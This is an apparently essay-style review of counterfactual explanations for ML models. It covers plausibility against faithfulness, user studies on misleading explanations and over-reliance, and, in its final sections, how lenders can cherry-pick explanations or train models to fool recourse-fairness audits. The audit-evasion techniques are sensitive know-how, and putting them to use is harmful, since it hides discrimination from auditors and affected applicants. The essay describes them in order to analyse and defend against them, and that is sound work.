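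Generative models can also distort a record before the search starts. A decoder trained on few records from fishing crews may reconstruct a crew member's record with a regular salary. The explanation compares her real record with the decoded one, so it would list the salary as a necessary change even if the decision would change without it. Realistic output doesn't rule out adversarial examples either, since C-CHVAE produced some of the closest matches to an attack in the comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

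For images, researchers increasingly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. A common method is to add some noise to the original image and then steer each denoising step towards the target class. The steering adds a term s · ∇ log p(*y′* | *x*), where the gradient points in the direction that makes the target class *y′* more likely and s sets the strength. The method may have no separate penalty for implausibility, because the denoising itself is meant to keep the image realistic. Too much noise or steering can produce a convincing picture of a different patient.

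### Plausible advice can still be unachievable

A data manifold describes which features occur together, but not what happens when a person changes one of them. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore warn against treating a counterfactual as a list of recommended actions, because it describes the features a person needs to end up with but not how to get them. They propose looking for the smallest intervention, meaning the easiest set of actions that leads to approval once the actions have had their effects.

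The small lender illustrates the difference. It approves anyone whose score, 3*a* + 4*b* − 10, is at least 0, where *a* is income and *b* is savings. Suppose each extra unit of income leads the applicant at (0, 0) to save an extra half unit. If she raises her income by 2, her savings rise by 1 without further effort, and she reaches (2, 1), where the score is exactly 0.

She has acted on one feature, moving it by 2 units. But (2, 1) is at Manhattan distance 3, while the nearest approved point, (0, 2.5), is at distance 2.5. A search for the nearest counterfactual would therefore return (0, 2.5), which means saving 2.5 units more, even though raising her income by 2 might be easier.

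Suppose that a better-paid job means moving to an expensive city, where each extra unit of income costs her half a unit of savings. One of the distances considered earlier led to the advice (3.33, 0), which is to raise income by 3.33 and leave savings unchanged. If she raises her income by that much, her savings fall by 1.67, her score is −6.67, and the lender refuses her again. She would have to raise her income by 10 to be approved. The counterfactual could still pass any test of plausibility, because other customers may well have exactly the income and savings it describes.

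The causal graph is the same in both cases because it shows only which features affect which others, but the required raise is 2 or 10 depending on the size and direction of the effect. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Karimi and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and later developed a method that needs only the graph and finds recourse that works with high probability. For example, if the lender knew that each unit of income adds between 0.3 and 0.7 units of savings, it could recommend a raise of 2.4 and be confident that this would be enough. Lenders rarely know this about individual applicants, so I would treat most counterfactual advice as a target whose side effects still need checking.

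### When plausibility hides the model's flaws

Replacing "earn £31,000" with "earn more than £50,000" probably helps the applicant, even though it hides that £31,000 would get her approved. As Poyiadzi and colleagues point out, someone who follows advice into a region where the model is unreliable may get the loan and then default. But an auditor needs to know about the pocket of approvals around £31,000, because it is a flaw in the model. If the auditor sees only plausible counterfactuals, the model will appear to have a single sensible threshold.

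Here plausibility conflicts with faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model has learned. Validity can't settle the conflict, because the model approves both incomes. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a digit classifier that was more than 90% accurate. Three methods each turned a 9 into an image that the classifier was very confident was a 7. The image from Wachter's method was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and only the one from REVISE looked much like a 7. That realism may have come from REVISE's generative model instead of the classifier.

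They define a counterfactual as plausible if it could have come from p(*x* | *y′*), the real distribution of inputs in the target class, and as faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. To sample from the learned distribution, they start with a random input and repeatedly change it in small, partly random steps that tend to lower its energy. An input's energy for a class is the negative of the model's raw score for that class, so low energy means a high score.

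Implausibility is then the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases in the target class, and unfaithfulness is the average distance to the samples from the model. Suppose the approved applicants in the income example earn 52, 60 and 68, and sampling from the model gives 31.5, 31.5 and 60. The two measures rank the advice in opposite orders:

| Advice | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
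|---|---|---|
| Earn 31 | 29 | 10 |
| Earn 51 | 9 | 16 |

A plausibility measure based on averages can penalize rare but real cases, as a prototype does. An income of 60 scores better than 52 because it is in the middle, although both belong to real approved applicants. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their distances may not suit every kind of data.

Their method, ECCCo, searches for faithful counterfactuals and lets them be only as plausible as the model allows. It minimises

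L(*x′*, *y′*) + λ₁ · d(*x*, *x′*) + λ₂ · E(*x′* | *y′*) + λ₃ · Ω(*x′*)

L is an ordinary classification loss, and d keeps the change small. E is the energy, so the third term draws the search towards inputs that are typical of the target class according to the model. Ω penalizes uncertainty using conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to determine which labels are reasonable for an input. The penalty grows when more than one label is reasonable. A variant called ECCCo+ also restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

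Altmeyer and colleagues compared the methods on eight data sets. The results for California house prices show the conflict most clearly. The researchers used two groups of neural networks. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other consisted of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
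|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE gave the most plausible counterfactuals, while ECCCo gave the least plausible but most faithful ones. An auditor who saw only the REVISE results would think those networks had learned more realistic patterns than they had. For the joint energy models, the two methods were about equally faithful and the gap in plausibility was much smaller. This supports the claim that the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness mostly disappears when the model has learned realistic patterns.

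ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness is modest. It reduced unfaithfulness by about 9% compared with Wachter's method on the ordinary networks, and the differences on the digit images were in the third decimal place. ECCCo lowers the same energy that the researchers used to generate the samples for the unfaithfulness score, so we should expect it to do well on that score. They report that it sometimes overshoots on the energy term, so a strange counterfactual from ECCCo could result from the search rather than the model. They did not test decision trees because measuring unfaithfulness requires the model's gradients. ECCCo and REVISE also generally require larger changes than Wachter's method.

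### Medical images

The same conflict matters in medicine, where a clinician may use a counterfactual image to work out which features a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier detects brain tumours from a bright patch, but the tumours in the training images usually come with swelling. A generative model that has learned to produce realistic tumours will add both, and the clinician may wrongly conclude that the classifier uses swelling. A generative model that has learned to produce clean images will also hide it from the clinician if a faint scanner artefact alone is enough to flip the classifier's decision.

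One scan has many possible counterfactuals, and some generative methods do too little to narrow them down. Murtaza (2026) warns in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* that the resulting counterfactual can include differences irrelevant to the explanation, and proposes another generative method in response.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, measured how far generated images drift from the originals. They used brain scans from 110 patients and 1,250 images of skin lesions, with an existing classifier for each dataset. They tried to alter 560 scans and 277 lesion images that the classifiers had labelled healthy or benign so that the classifiers would label them diseased.

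Their own method doesn't use a generative model. It first covers up parts of images that the classifier labels as diseased, to find the pixels that are enough to produce that label. In the stricter version, removing those pixels must also change the label. For a new healthy image, the method finds the most similar diseased image and moves the pixel values in a small patch towards those of the important pixels. If this doesn't flip the decision, it makes larger changes and then tries a larger patch.

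They compared this with GANterfactual, which trains two networks against each other to produce realistic images, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it flipped the decision and stayed within a chosen distance of the original. The largest distance they allowed was the 99th percentile of distances between pairs of images in the data set. By both pixel-based measures, all of GANterfactual's brain scans exceeded this limit, so each altered scan was farther from its original than 99% of the image pairs were from each other.

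The stricter version of the new method succeeded on 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images at much tighter limits. At looser limits, the two generative methods had higher success rates on the skin images. GANterfactual's outputs also resembled one another far more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one standard transformation and applied it to every image. Some of the diffusion model's outputs showed a completely different lesion or scan.

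These results are good evidence that generative methods change much more than they need to, but they don't directly show which changes the classifier ignored. Kelly and colleagues also designed their method to make small changes, and ran both competing methods with default training settings. No clinicians evaluated the images, and the paper leaves their usefulness to clinicians as a question for future work. The images are meant for auditing the classifier and needn't look like real disease, so a clinician who took one as a picture of how a tumour develops would be misreading it.

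### Changing the model instead

If the model itself had no pocket of approvals around £31,000, a faithful counterfactual would also be plausible. This is the idea behind Counterfactual Training, the 2026 method by Altmeyer and colleagues that reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. The finished ones have a different role. For each, the method picks a real record *x⁺* from the target class and adds this term to the training loss:

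λ · [E(*x⁺*, *y′*) − E(*x′*, *y′*)]

Training reduces the term by lowering the energy of the real record and raising that of the counterfactual. In the income example, the search would find 31, and training would make the model less likely to approve 31 and more likely to approve a real case such as 52. As the counterfactuals become more like real records, the two effects increasingly cancel out.

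The method can also protect features that people can't change, such as age. It sets the real record's age equal to the counterfactual's, so the model is penalized only for unrealistic values of other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear model less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others, under certain assumptions about the data.

They tested it on four artificial data sets, four real tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits, comparing it with the same kind of neural network trained in the standard way. The table gives the results for the real data. The costs are for counterfactuals that do not change age or, for the digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels. The validity figures are for searches without that restriction.

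| Data set | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary training | Valid counterfactuals, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | no clear change | no clear change | 99% | 68% |
| California house prices | −11% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
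| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% | 100% |

The gains in plausibility were larger on some artificial data, reaching 59% on a set of concentric circles. A second measure, which compares the distribution of counterfactuals with that of the real data, fell by between 25% and 63% on the four tables of real data. The models also became much more resistant to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, a data set about borrowers in financial distress, where it fell substantially.

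After Counterfactual Training, the search failed to find a valid counterfactual for 28% of cases in the credit card data, compared with none before. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that this is not a defect, because the training deliberately removes low-cost, implausible counterfactuals and a longer search can find more of the remaining ones. But the plausibility and cost figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so they leave out people for whom the search failed. A refused applicant may be worse off with no advice than with slightly unrealistic advice.

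Protecting age stopped the credit card model from relying on it altogether, but made the Give Me Some Credit model more sensitive to it. Even when the protection works, other features can act as proxies for age. A model owner could also misuse the protection to steer explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change.

Counterfactual Training takes longer than ordinary training, but using it for only the second half of training also produced improvements. It worked best with counterfactuals from ECCCo. Those from REVISE improved plausibility less and were more likely to reduce it, probably because they depend heavily on the generative model. A method that makes explanations look realistic is therefore a poor choice for finding the flaws that training needs to correct.

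## How counterfactuals mislead the people who read them

A counterfactual can be valid, plausible and faithful to the model and still leave its reader with a false belief. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of diabetes, and the explanation is that her predicted risk would be average if her insulin level were lower. Her doctor might conclude that lowering her insulin would protect her, although the model has only learned that high insulin and diabetes are correlated. If the prediction is wrong, the doctor might believe it anyway because the explanation seems sensible. The doctor might also assume that only her insulin matters, when a lower weight would have changed the prediction too.

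These errors can happen even if nobody deliberately picks a convenient counterfactual. Testing the software won't reveal them, because the explanation itself is correct. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that found more than 100 counterfactual methods, only about 7% of which had been tested on users. The evidence therefore comes from a few experiments, in some of which the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

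### Mistaking the model for the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 participants, divided into three groups, to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earns less than £30,000 a year. The explanation group also received a counterfactual for each fact, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

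Tešić and Hahn invented the system and chose the nine facts to differ in how they relate to pay. An advanced degree plausibly raises a salary, an office plant has nothing to do with it, and renting a penthouse is more likely a result of earning well. Participants rated each fact from 0 to 100 on how well it predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more. The recommendation measured causal belief, since someone can think that penthouse tenants earn a lot without advising Tom to rent a penthouse.

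The explanation group gave stronger recommendations than either other group (p < .001 for both comparisons, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance). The prediction alone had no detectable effect on recommendations. The prediction and explanation groups gave similar ratings for how well the facts predict salary, so the counterfactuals hadn't simply convinced people that the facts were better predictors.

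The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation. It was absent for the two facts that most plausibly do affect pay, a degree and the choice between public and private sector, perhaps because people already recommended those strongly. It was present across the other seven, which include the plant and the penthouse. People made the error even though every counterfactual was explicitly about what the AI system would have predicted.

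In a second experiment, with 271 new participants, half of each group also read a warning. Those who received counterfactuals read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary may not cause it, and that the explanations describe only the correlations the system learned. They saw this warning on a separate page and again before the questions.

The warning weakened the recommendations of people who had read counterfactuals (p = .01), to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But in this larger experiment the prediction alone also strengthened recommendations, and the warning had no detectable effect on that increase. People who had read both the counterfactuals and the warning still gave stronger recommendations than people who had never heard of the AI system.

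It is unclear how well this would carry over to a hospital or a bank. Participants spent less than nine minutes on the task and faced no consequences for bad advice, and a patient may read a warning once or not at all. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as much effect in unfamiliar subjects, because the effect was clearest where people saw little connection between the fact and salary. They also suggest that counterfactuals that change several facts at once might affect beliefs less than the ones they tested, which changed only one.

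How much the error matters depends on what the reader wants. A refused loan applicant wants the model to change its decision, so a true statement about the model is useful to her, though it may leave out side effects of her actions. Tom wants to earn more, and changing the prediction won't raise his pay. Like Tom, a patient wants to change the outcome itself. She wants to avoid the disease, not just lower her risk score.

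### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can make people more confident about a system without making them better at predicting it. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating XAI* (2021) with 45 people who didn't have diabetes. The participants imagined that they did, and an invented system advised them to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual.

One group received counterfactuals in the form of if-then rules, which gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed. For temperature, the threshold was 26 degrees, above which the system advised a higher dose. Another group saw two similar past situations, one where the advice given was right and one where different advice was right. A third group got no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand.

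After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and identified the factor that decided it. The rules helped people identify the deciding factor, but neither type of explanation made them significantly better at predicting the advice. People who read rules also rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations. Across all participants, these ratings had no significant relationship with either test score.

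The advice may have been too easy to guess for explanations to help much, since people without an explanation identified the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time. Counterfactuals have done better in other studies. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured how accurately people could predict what a simulated drink-driving advice app would do. Delaney and colleagues report that counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the app more than causal explanations or no explanation did. They also describe an earlier study by Lim and colleagues, in which counterfactuals improved performance, but no more than other kinds of explanation.

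### Following wrong advice

In a second experiment with 45 new participants, van der Waa and colleagues made the insulin system wrong in a third of cases. Participants learned after each practice decision whether it was correct, so they could learn when to distrust the system. They then made 30 decisions with its help.

People followed the advice significantly more often when it came with examples (p < .001) or rules (p = .049) than when it came with no explanation. The result for rules is fragile because it barely reached significance and was affected by the exclusion of one participant, who followed the advice a third of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

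The paper concludes that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong, but it doesn't give a separate rate for wrong advice. Its results allow a rough estimate of the effect, because participants had two options and the system was right two-thirds of the time. If explanations made people follow the advice 10 percentage points more often without changing their accuracy, they would follow right advice 7.5 points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often. Accuracy did rise slightly, so the true increase for wrong advice may be less than 1.5 times the overall increase.

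The best evidence that counterfactuals can reduce this problem comes from *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023). Seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how far each patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning. They could then revise their judgments after seeing a neural network's assessment.

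Every participant worked under two conditions. In one, the system showed the three features that mattered most to its assessment. In the other, it also showed counterfactuals generated by DiCE, which described how the patient's movements would have to differ for the assessment to change. Each condition included three cases where the system was right and five where it was wrong.

When the system was wrong, consulting it made people less accurate than they had been on their own, but adding counterfactuals made the drop smaller. With features alone, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by 8.6 points for therapists and 18.0 for students. With counterfactuals added, it fell by 2.8 points for therapists and 14.0 for students.

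This is compatible with the insulin study because the comparisons were different. Van der Waa and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations, while Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals with a display of important features, which may also encourage people to trust the system. Counterfactuals could be safer than that display and still be more persuasive than unexplained advice.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136, and it combines two opposite effects. People accepted fewer wrong outputs, but they also rejected more right ones:

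| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| More right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

The students became more sceptical mainly of wrong outputs. The therapists became about equally sceptical of right and wrong outputs, and made more correct decisions overall only because most of the outputs in the experiment were wrong. That improvement was significant only at the 10% level. If the system had been right in 80 of 100 cases and the therapists had changed their behaviour by the same proportions, they would have rejected about 23 more right outputs and about 6 more wrong ones, leaving them with about 17 fewer correct decisions. The students would have made about as many correct decisions as before.

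Some of the benefit may have come from people spending longer on each case rather than from the content of the counterfactuals. They took an average of 75 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 57 without. Both conditions required people to make their own assessment before seeing the system's, which is a common remedy for over-reliance, but wrong outputs still made them less accurate.

### Trust is not the same as reliance

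Lee and Chew's participants also rated their trust in the system, which averaged 74 out of 100 with features alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. The lower rating was closer to the system's accuracy in the experiment, where it got three of eight cases right. But participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and were less inclined to use it in practice. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the ones that made people more careful.

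*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how much people relied on a system's answers instead of asking how much they trusted it. Interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values that would change the decision, increased reliance compared with no explanation, while single-value counterfactuals had no significant effect. The increase from intervals disappeared when the researchers hid important features from participants.

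Relying more on a system is an improvement only when its outputs are correct. The paper treats greater reliance as a sign of trust, while Lee and Chew count agreement with a wrong output as a failure. A bank that reads that an explanation "promotes trust" needs to know whether people relied more on correct outputs only or on all outputs.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore tested showing users counter-explanations, which give reasons against the system's answer, when their reported trust was above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and improved final decisions in almost all the settings tested. Counter-explanations aren't counterfactuals, but a lender or hospital could use a similar rule to decide when to show a warning.

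### Taking one route for the only one

A counterfactual can be true and still mislead a reader who takes it for the only way to change the decision. A loan applicant who is told she would be approved if she saved 2.5 units more may give up if she can't, even though the lender would also approve her with a higher income.

The evidence for this error is less direct. It suggests that a single counterfactual is often the wrong one to show, and that readers may not notice that others are missing. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. The researchers then gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days and built a model of how they choose between counterfactuals, which predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. Someone who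 sees only the nearest counterfactual therefore has a substantial chance of missing one she would prefer.

A reader may be satisfied with an explanation that leaves those alternatives out. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings from about 200 people. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to work, and less on completeness. The ratings measure opinions of explanations, not decisions based on them, so they don't establish that anyone overlooked a better option.

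People do sometimes think of alternatives when they know something about the subject. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) tested an explanation for a diagnosis of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head. According to the explanation, the app would have suggested migraine if the user's scalp and jaw hadn't hurt. This was medically valid, but participants understood it less well than a similar explanation for migraine. The researchers suggest that people may have wondered whether the pain could come from another serious condition, such as a stroke. A counterfactual can't answer that question if it compares only two diagnoses.

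Readers may also misjudge what a counterfactual represents. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to create their own counterfactuals by editing images that a model had misclassified, people made larger changes than necessary, bringing the images closer to a typical member of the other class. A reader who expects the same of a counterfactual might assume that an income of £45,000 is typical of approved applicants, when it is only just enough for this applicant to be approved.

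Showing several counterfactuals is an obvious remedy. Lee and Chew's system generated three for each case, but they didn't compare this with showing one, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the extra options helped.

### Event fingerprints for water networks

All three errors could affect the operators of a water network, who must decide whether an alarm means a burst pipe or a broken sensor. In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) propose giving them counterfactual "event fingerprints". Their software predicts the pressure at each sensor from the other sensors' readings, and raises an alarm if any prediction is too far from the actual reading. It then searches past readings from normal operation for the closest set that would not have raised the alarm. The fingerprint is the difference between those readings and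 the current ones.

The operator sees a map of the network that shows how much each sensor's reading would have to change. Together, these changes form the event's fingerprint. If four sensors normally read about 50 and one drops to 30, the fingerprint might be (0, 0, 0, +20), which points to a fault in that sensor. A leak usually lowers the pressure in several places, so its fingerprint might be (+2, +7, +3, +1). A classifier uses these patterns to label the event as a leak or a sensor fault. Another counterfactual shows how the fingerprint would have to differ for the label to change.

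Artelt and colleagues tested the method on two simulated networks. In the more realistic one, which had 29 pressure sensors, decision trees labelled 91% of small leaks correctly when they used fingerprints, compared with 32% when they used only the prediction errors. A classifier that compares each event with similar past ones did well with either input, and fingerprints improved its results much less.

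These results show that fingerprints contain information a classifier can use, but the researchers did not test whether operators can use fingerprints, and call a user study an essential next step. They say they want to improve operators' understanding and trust, but in the insulin study, explanations made people follow advice more often without making them significantly more accurate.

An operator could misread a fingerprint even if nobody had tampered with the detector's training data. The fingerprint shows which readings would have avoided the alarm, so the sensor with the largest change isn't necessarily next to the leak. The search returns only the normal readings closest to the actual ones, though others might also have avoided the alarm. The classifier has only two labels, "leak" and "sensor fault", so if a failed pump set off the alarm, the operator would get one of those labels and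 a map that seemed to support it.

### Experts and lay readers

Of these errors, only over-reliance is supported by evidence from experts, and most of that evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. *Fool Me Once* (2024) reports a large experiment in which clinical experts used a simulated decision-support system. Text explanations led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with highlighted areas of the image. Counterfactuals are often presented as text too, as Lee and Chew's were.

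*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes another study, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. This drop is the combined effect of the predictions and explanations, so the explanations may not have caused it.

The evidence that experts over-rely on model outputs when given counterfactuals comes from Lee and Chew's study of seven therapists, who made 56 decisions in each condition. Wrong outputs harmed the therapists' decisions less than the students', which suggests that expertise offers some protection. But with counterfactuals, the therapists were less selective than the students about which outputs they rejected.

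Only the lay participants in Tešić and Hahn's experiments have been shown to mistake a statement about the model for one about the world. Doctors may be harder to mislead about well-understood causes of disease, but hospitals also use models to find patterns that doctors don't already know, where medical knowledge offers less protection. The indirect evidence on whether people mistake one route to a different outcome for the only one also comes mainly from lay people. None of the experiments described here gave counterfactuals to loan officers or plant operators.

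## Models and training data altered to distort explanations

In the salary experiment, people took counterfactuals as career advice without anyone trying to mislead them. A company or an outsider can also distort explanations on purpose. How much they can distort them depends on whether they control the choice of explanation, the model, or some of its training data.

### Choosing which counterfactual to show

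A lender can mislead an applicant without changing its model, because most refusals have many valid counterfactuals and the lender chooses which one to show. Suppose the invented lender still uses the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 10, where *a* is income and *b* is savings, but adds 5 points for men. A woman at (0, 0) scores −10. If changing sex counts as one unit of Manhattan distance, her nearest counterfactual is a man with savings of 1.25, at a distance of 2.25. The nearest one that leaves her sex unchanged has savings of 2.5, at a distance of 2.5.

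Suppose a model rejects a woman's loan application but would have approved it either if she were a man or if she had more savings. The first counterfactual is evidence of discrimination, but a lender that wants to hide it can show only the second, which gives her a savings target. The lender can justify this choice because many methods hold fixed the features that people can't change, so that applicants get advice they can act on. An auditor looking for discrimination, however, needs counterfactuals in which those features vary.

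The motive may also be commercial. If the lender sells savings accounts, it can tell the applicant to save 2.5 units more without mentioning that raising her income by 3.33 units would also be enough.

In 2023 Brughmans and colleagues compared 12 counterfactual methods on 40 data sets and found high levels of disagreement between them. A provider with access to several methods could use this disagreement to choose an explanation that includes a feature they want to blame or leaves out one they want to hide.

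Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this ambiguity is a fundamental problem for laws that require explanations. They call a context adversarial when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant often do. They concluded that explanations computed after the decision can't provide the transparency those laws are meant to bring.

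That conclusion seems too strong for counterfactuals, because someone can check each one. An applicant can save 2.5 units and apply again, and a regulator can submit the altered record to the model. But checking one counterfactual doesn't reveal the ones the lender withheld. Even the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested doesn't settle who picks the variation in a person's data.

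An auditor can take the choice of method and distance away from the lender by fixing both, then compare the average change each group needs for approval. A man at (0, 0) scores −5, so he needs only 1.25 in extra savings, half of what the woman needs. A difference that large would fail most audits, unless the lender had trained its model to pass them.

### Training a model to pass the audit

Slack and colleagues showed that a model owner can train a model for which recourse is about equally difficult, on average, for two groups. During training, the owner also finds a small, fixed change to the input, called δ (delta), that makes recourse much easier for the group the owner favours.

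In the paper's illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year. When the auditor searches from his real record, the resulting advice is about as demanding as what women get. The lender can apply δ first, run the same search, and give him advice that is much easier to follow.

The trick works because hill-climbing methods can stop at different local optima when they start from slightly different inputs. Suppose a man asks to borrow £10,000, and the model's score is lowest for loans of £10,020. The score rises slowly as the loan gets smaller, reaching the approval threshold at £5,000, and quickly as it gets larger, reaching the threshold at £10,200. A search that starts at £10,000 moves towards smaller loans, because the score improves in that direction, and the resulting advice is to borrow £5,000 less. If the lender first adds £50 to his request, the search starts on the other side of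 the low point and stops at £10,200, which is £200 more than he asked for.

A neural network is flexible enough to learn such a scoring rule. Training can place the rule's low points so that a search starting from a real record goes farther than one starting from a shifted record.

To state the owner's goal, write A(*x*) for the counterfactual that a search starting at *x* returns, and d for distance. Averaged over refused applicants, the owner wants

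d(*x*, A(*x*)) for women ≈ d(*x*, A(*x*)) for men ≫ d(*x*, A(*x* + δ)) for men

The last distance starts from the man's real record, so it represents the effort he would really have to make. The training balances five aims:

- The model should predict accurately.
- The costs that the auditor sees should be about equal for the two groups.
- The shift should be small.
- The model should approve the shifted records, or come close to approving them.
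- A search from a shifted record should end near the real one.

The owner doesn't need to know how the auditor's software searches for counterfactuals, as long as the method minimises an objective of the usual form and the owner can see the ones it returns.

Slack and colleagues tested this on two data sets. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States, and the model predicts whether each has violent crime. The favourable prediction is low risk, and the protected group, which the audit is meant to protect from discrimination, is communities where most residents are Black. In German Credit, the favourable prediction is low credit risk and the protected group is women. They trained a separate neural network to deceive each of four hill-climbing methods. These are the results for Communities and Crime, where an ordinary network was 81.2% accurate:

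| Auditor's method | Cost, protected group | Cost, other group | Cost, other group after shift | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Sparse variant of Wachter's method | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times | 81.1% |

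With Wachter's method, the changes required of the two groups differ in size by about 1%, so the model would pass almost any audit of this kind. The shift is also tiny, totaling 0.80 standard deviations across all 99 features, or less than 0.01 per feature on average. Ordinary models trained on the same data required clearly different amounts of change from the two groups, and the shift hardly affected them. The special training therefore both concealed an existing gap and created the easier route.

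The deception was less complete with DiCE. Its costs were about 16% higher for the protected group than for the other group, a gap that a strict auditor might have questioned.

On German Credit, the reductions were only 1.8 to 2.2 times. Slack and colleagues think this is because the search could change only 7 features there, which gives the owner less room to distort the model. Some of the shifts were also hard to call slight. The shifts totaled 2.50 standard deviations for the sparse variant and 2.21 for prototypes, but only 0.09 for the other two methods.

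Some of the published German Credit figures are also inconsistent. For prototypes, the paper gives average costs of 10.51 and 13.98 but reports a gap of 0.06 between them. A second average of about 10.45 would fit both that gap and the reported reduction, so 13.98 may be a misprint. If 13.98 is correct, the manipulated model would probably have failed the audit.

### Which checks would expose the model

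Slack and colleagues tested whether a manipulated model produces unrealistic counterfactuals, which could alert an auditor. They compared the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest correctly approved record with the distance from that record to its own nearest approved neighbour, and called the counterfactual an outlier if the first distance was larger. On Communities and Crime, the counterfactuals that Wachter's method and DiCE found after the shift, which required smaller changes, were outliers less often than the original ones. The paper contradicts itself about the counterfactuals that the auditor sees, which require larger changes. They look more realistic than an ordinary model's according to the text, but slightly less realistic according to a figure caption. In either case, a plausibility check would probably not have caught the owner.

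After the shift, the search found valid counterfactuals that were on average 1.76 units from the real records of the favoured group. An exact solver, which always returns the nearest counterfactual, could not have reported an average of 35.31, so the attack works only on methods that can miss the nearest one.

The owner also has to use the shift on real customers to benefit from it. An auditor who collected the explanations that men and women actually received, instead of generating new ones, would see that the men's advice was easier to follow. The published experiments don't include such an auditor.

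The owner in these experiments knows which method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that public agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. Prescribing a method in advance stops a lender from picking a convenient one, but it also lets the lender train a model to deceive that method. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a model trained to deceive one method would deceive another, and whether the manipulation would work on decision trees and other models common in high-stakes decisions.

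### Making the manipulation harder

Slack and colleagues tried three remedies. The first is to start the search somewhere other than the person's own record. They trained new deceptive models for Wachter's method on Communities and Crime with three alternative starting points:

| Start of the search | Cost, protected group | Cost, other group | Cost, other group after shift | Reduction | Accuracy |
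|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Average of approved records | 42.4 | 42.3 | 2.50 | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| Random point | 16.2 | 15.7 | 3.79 | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
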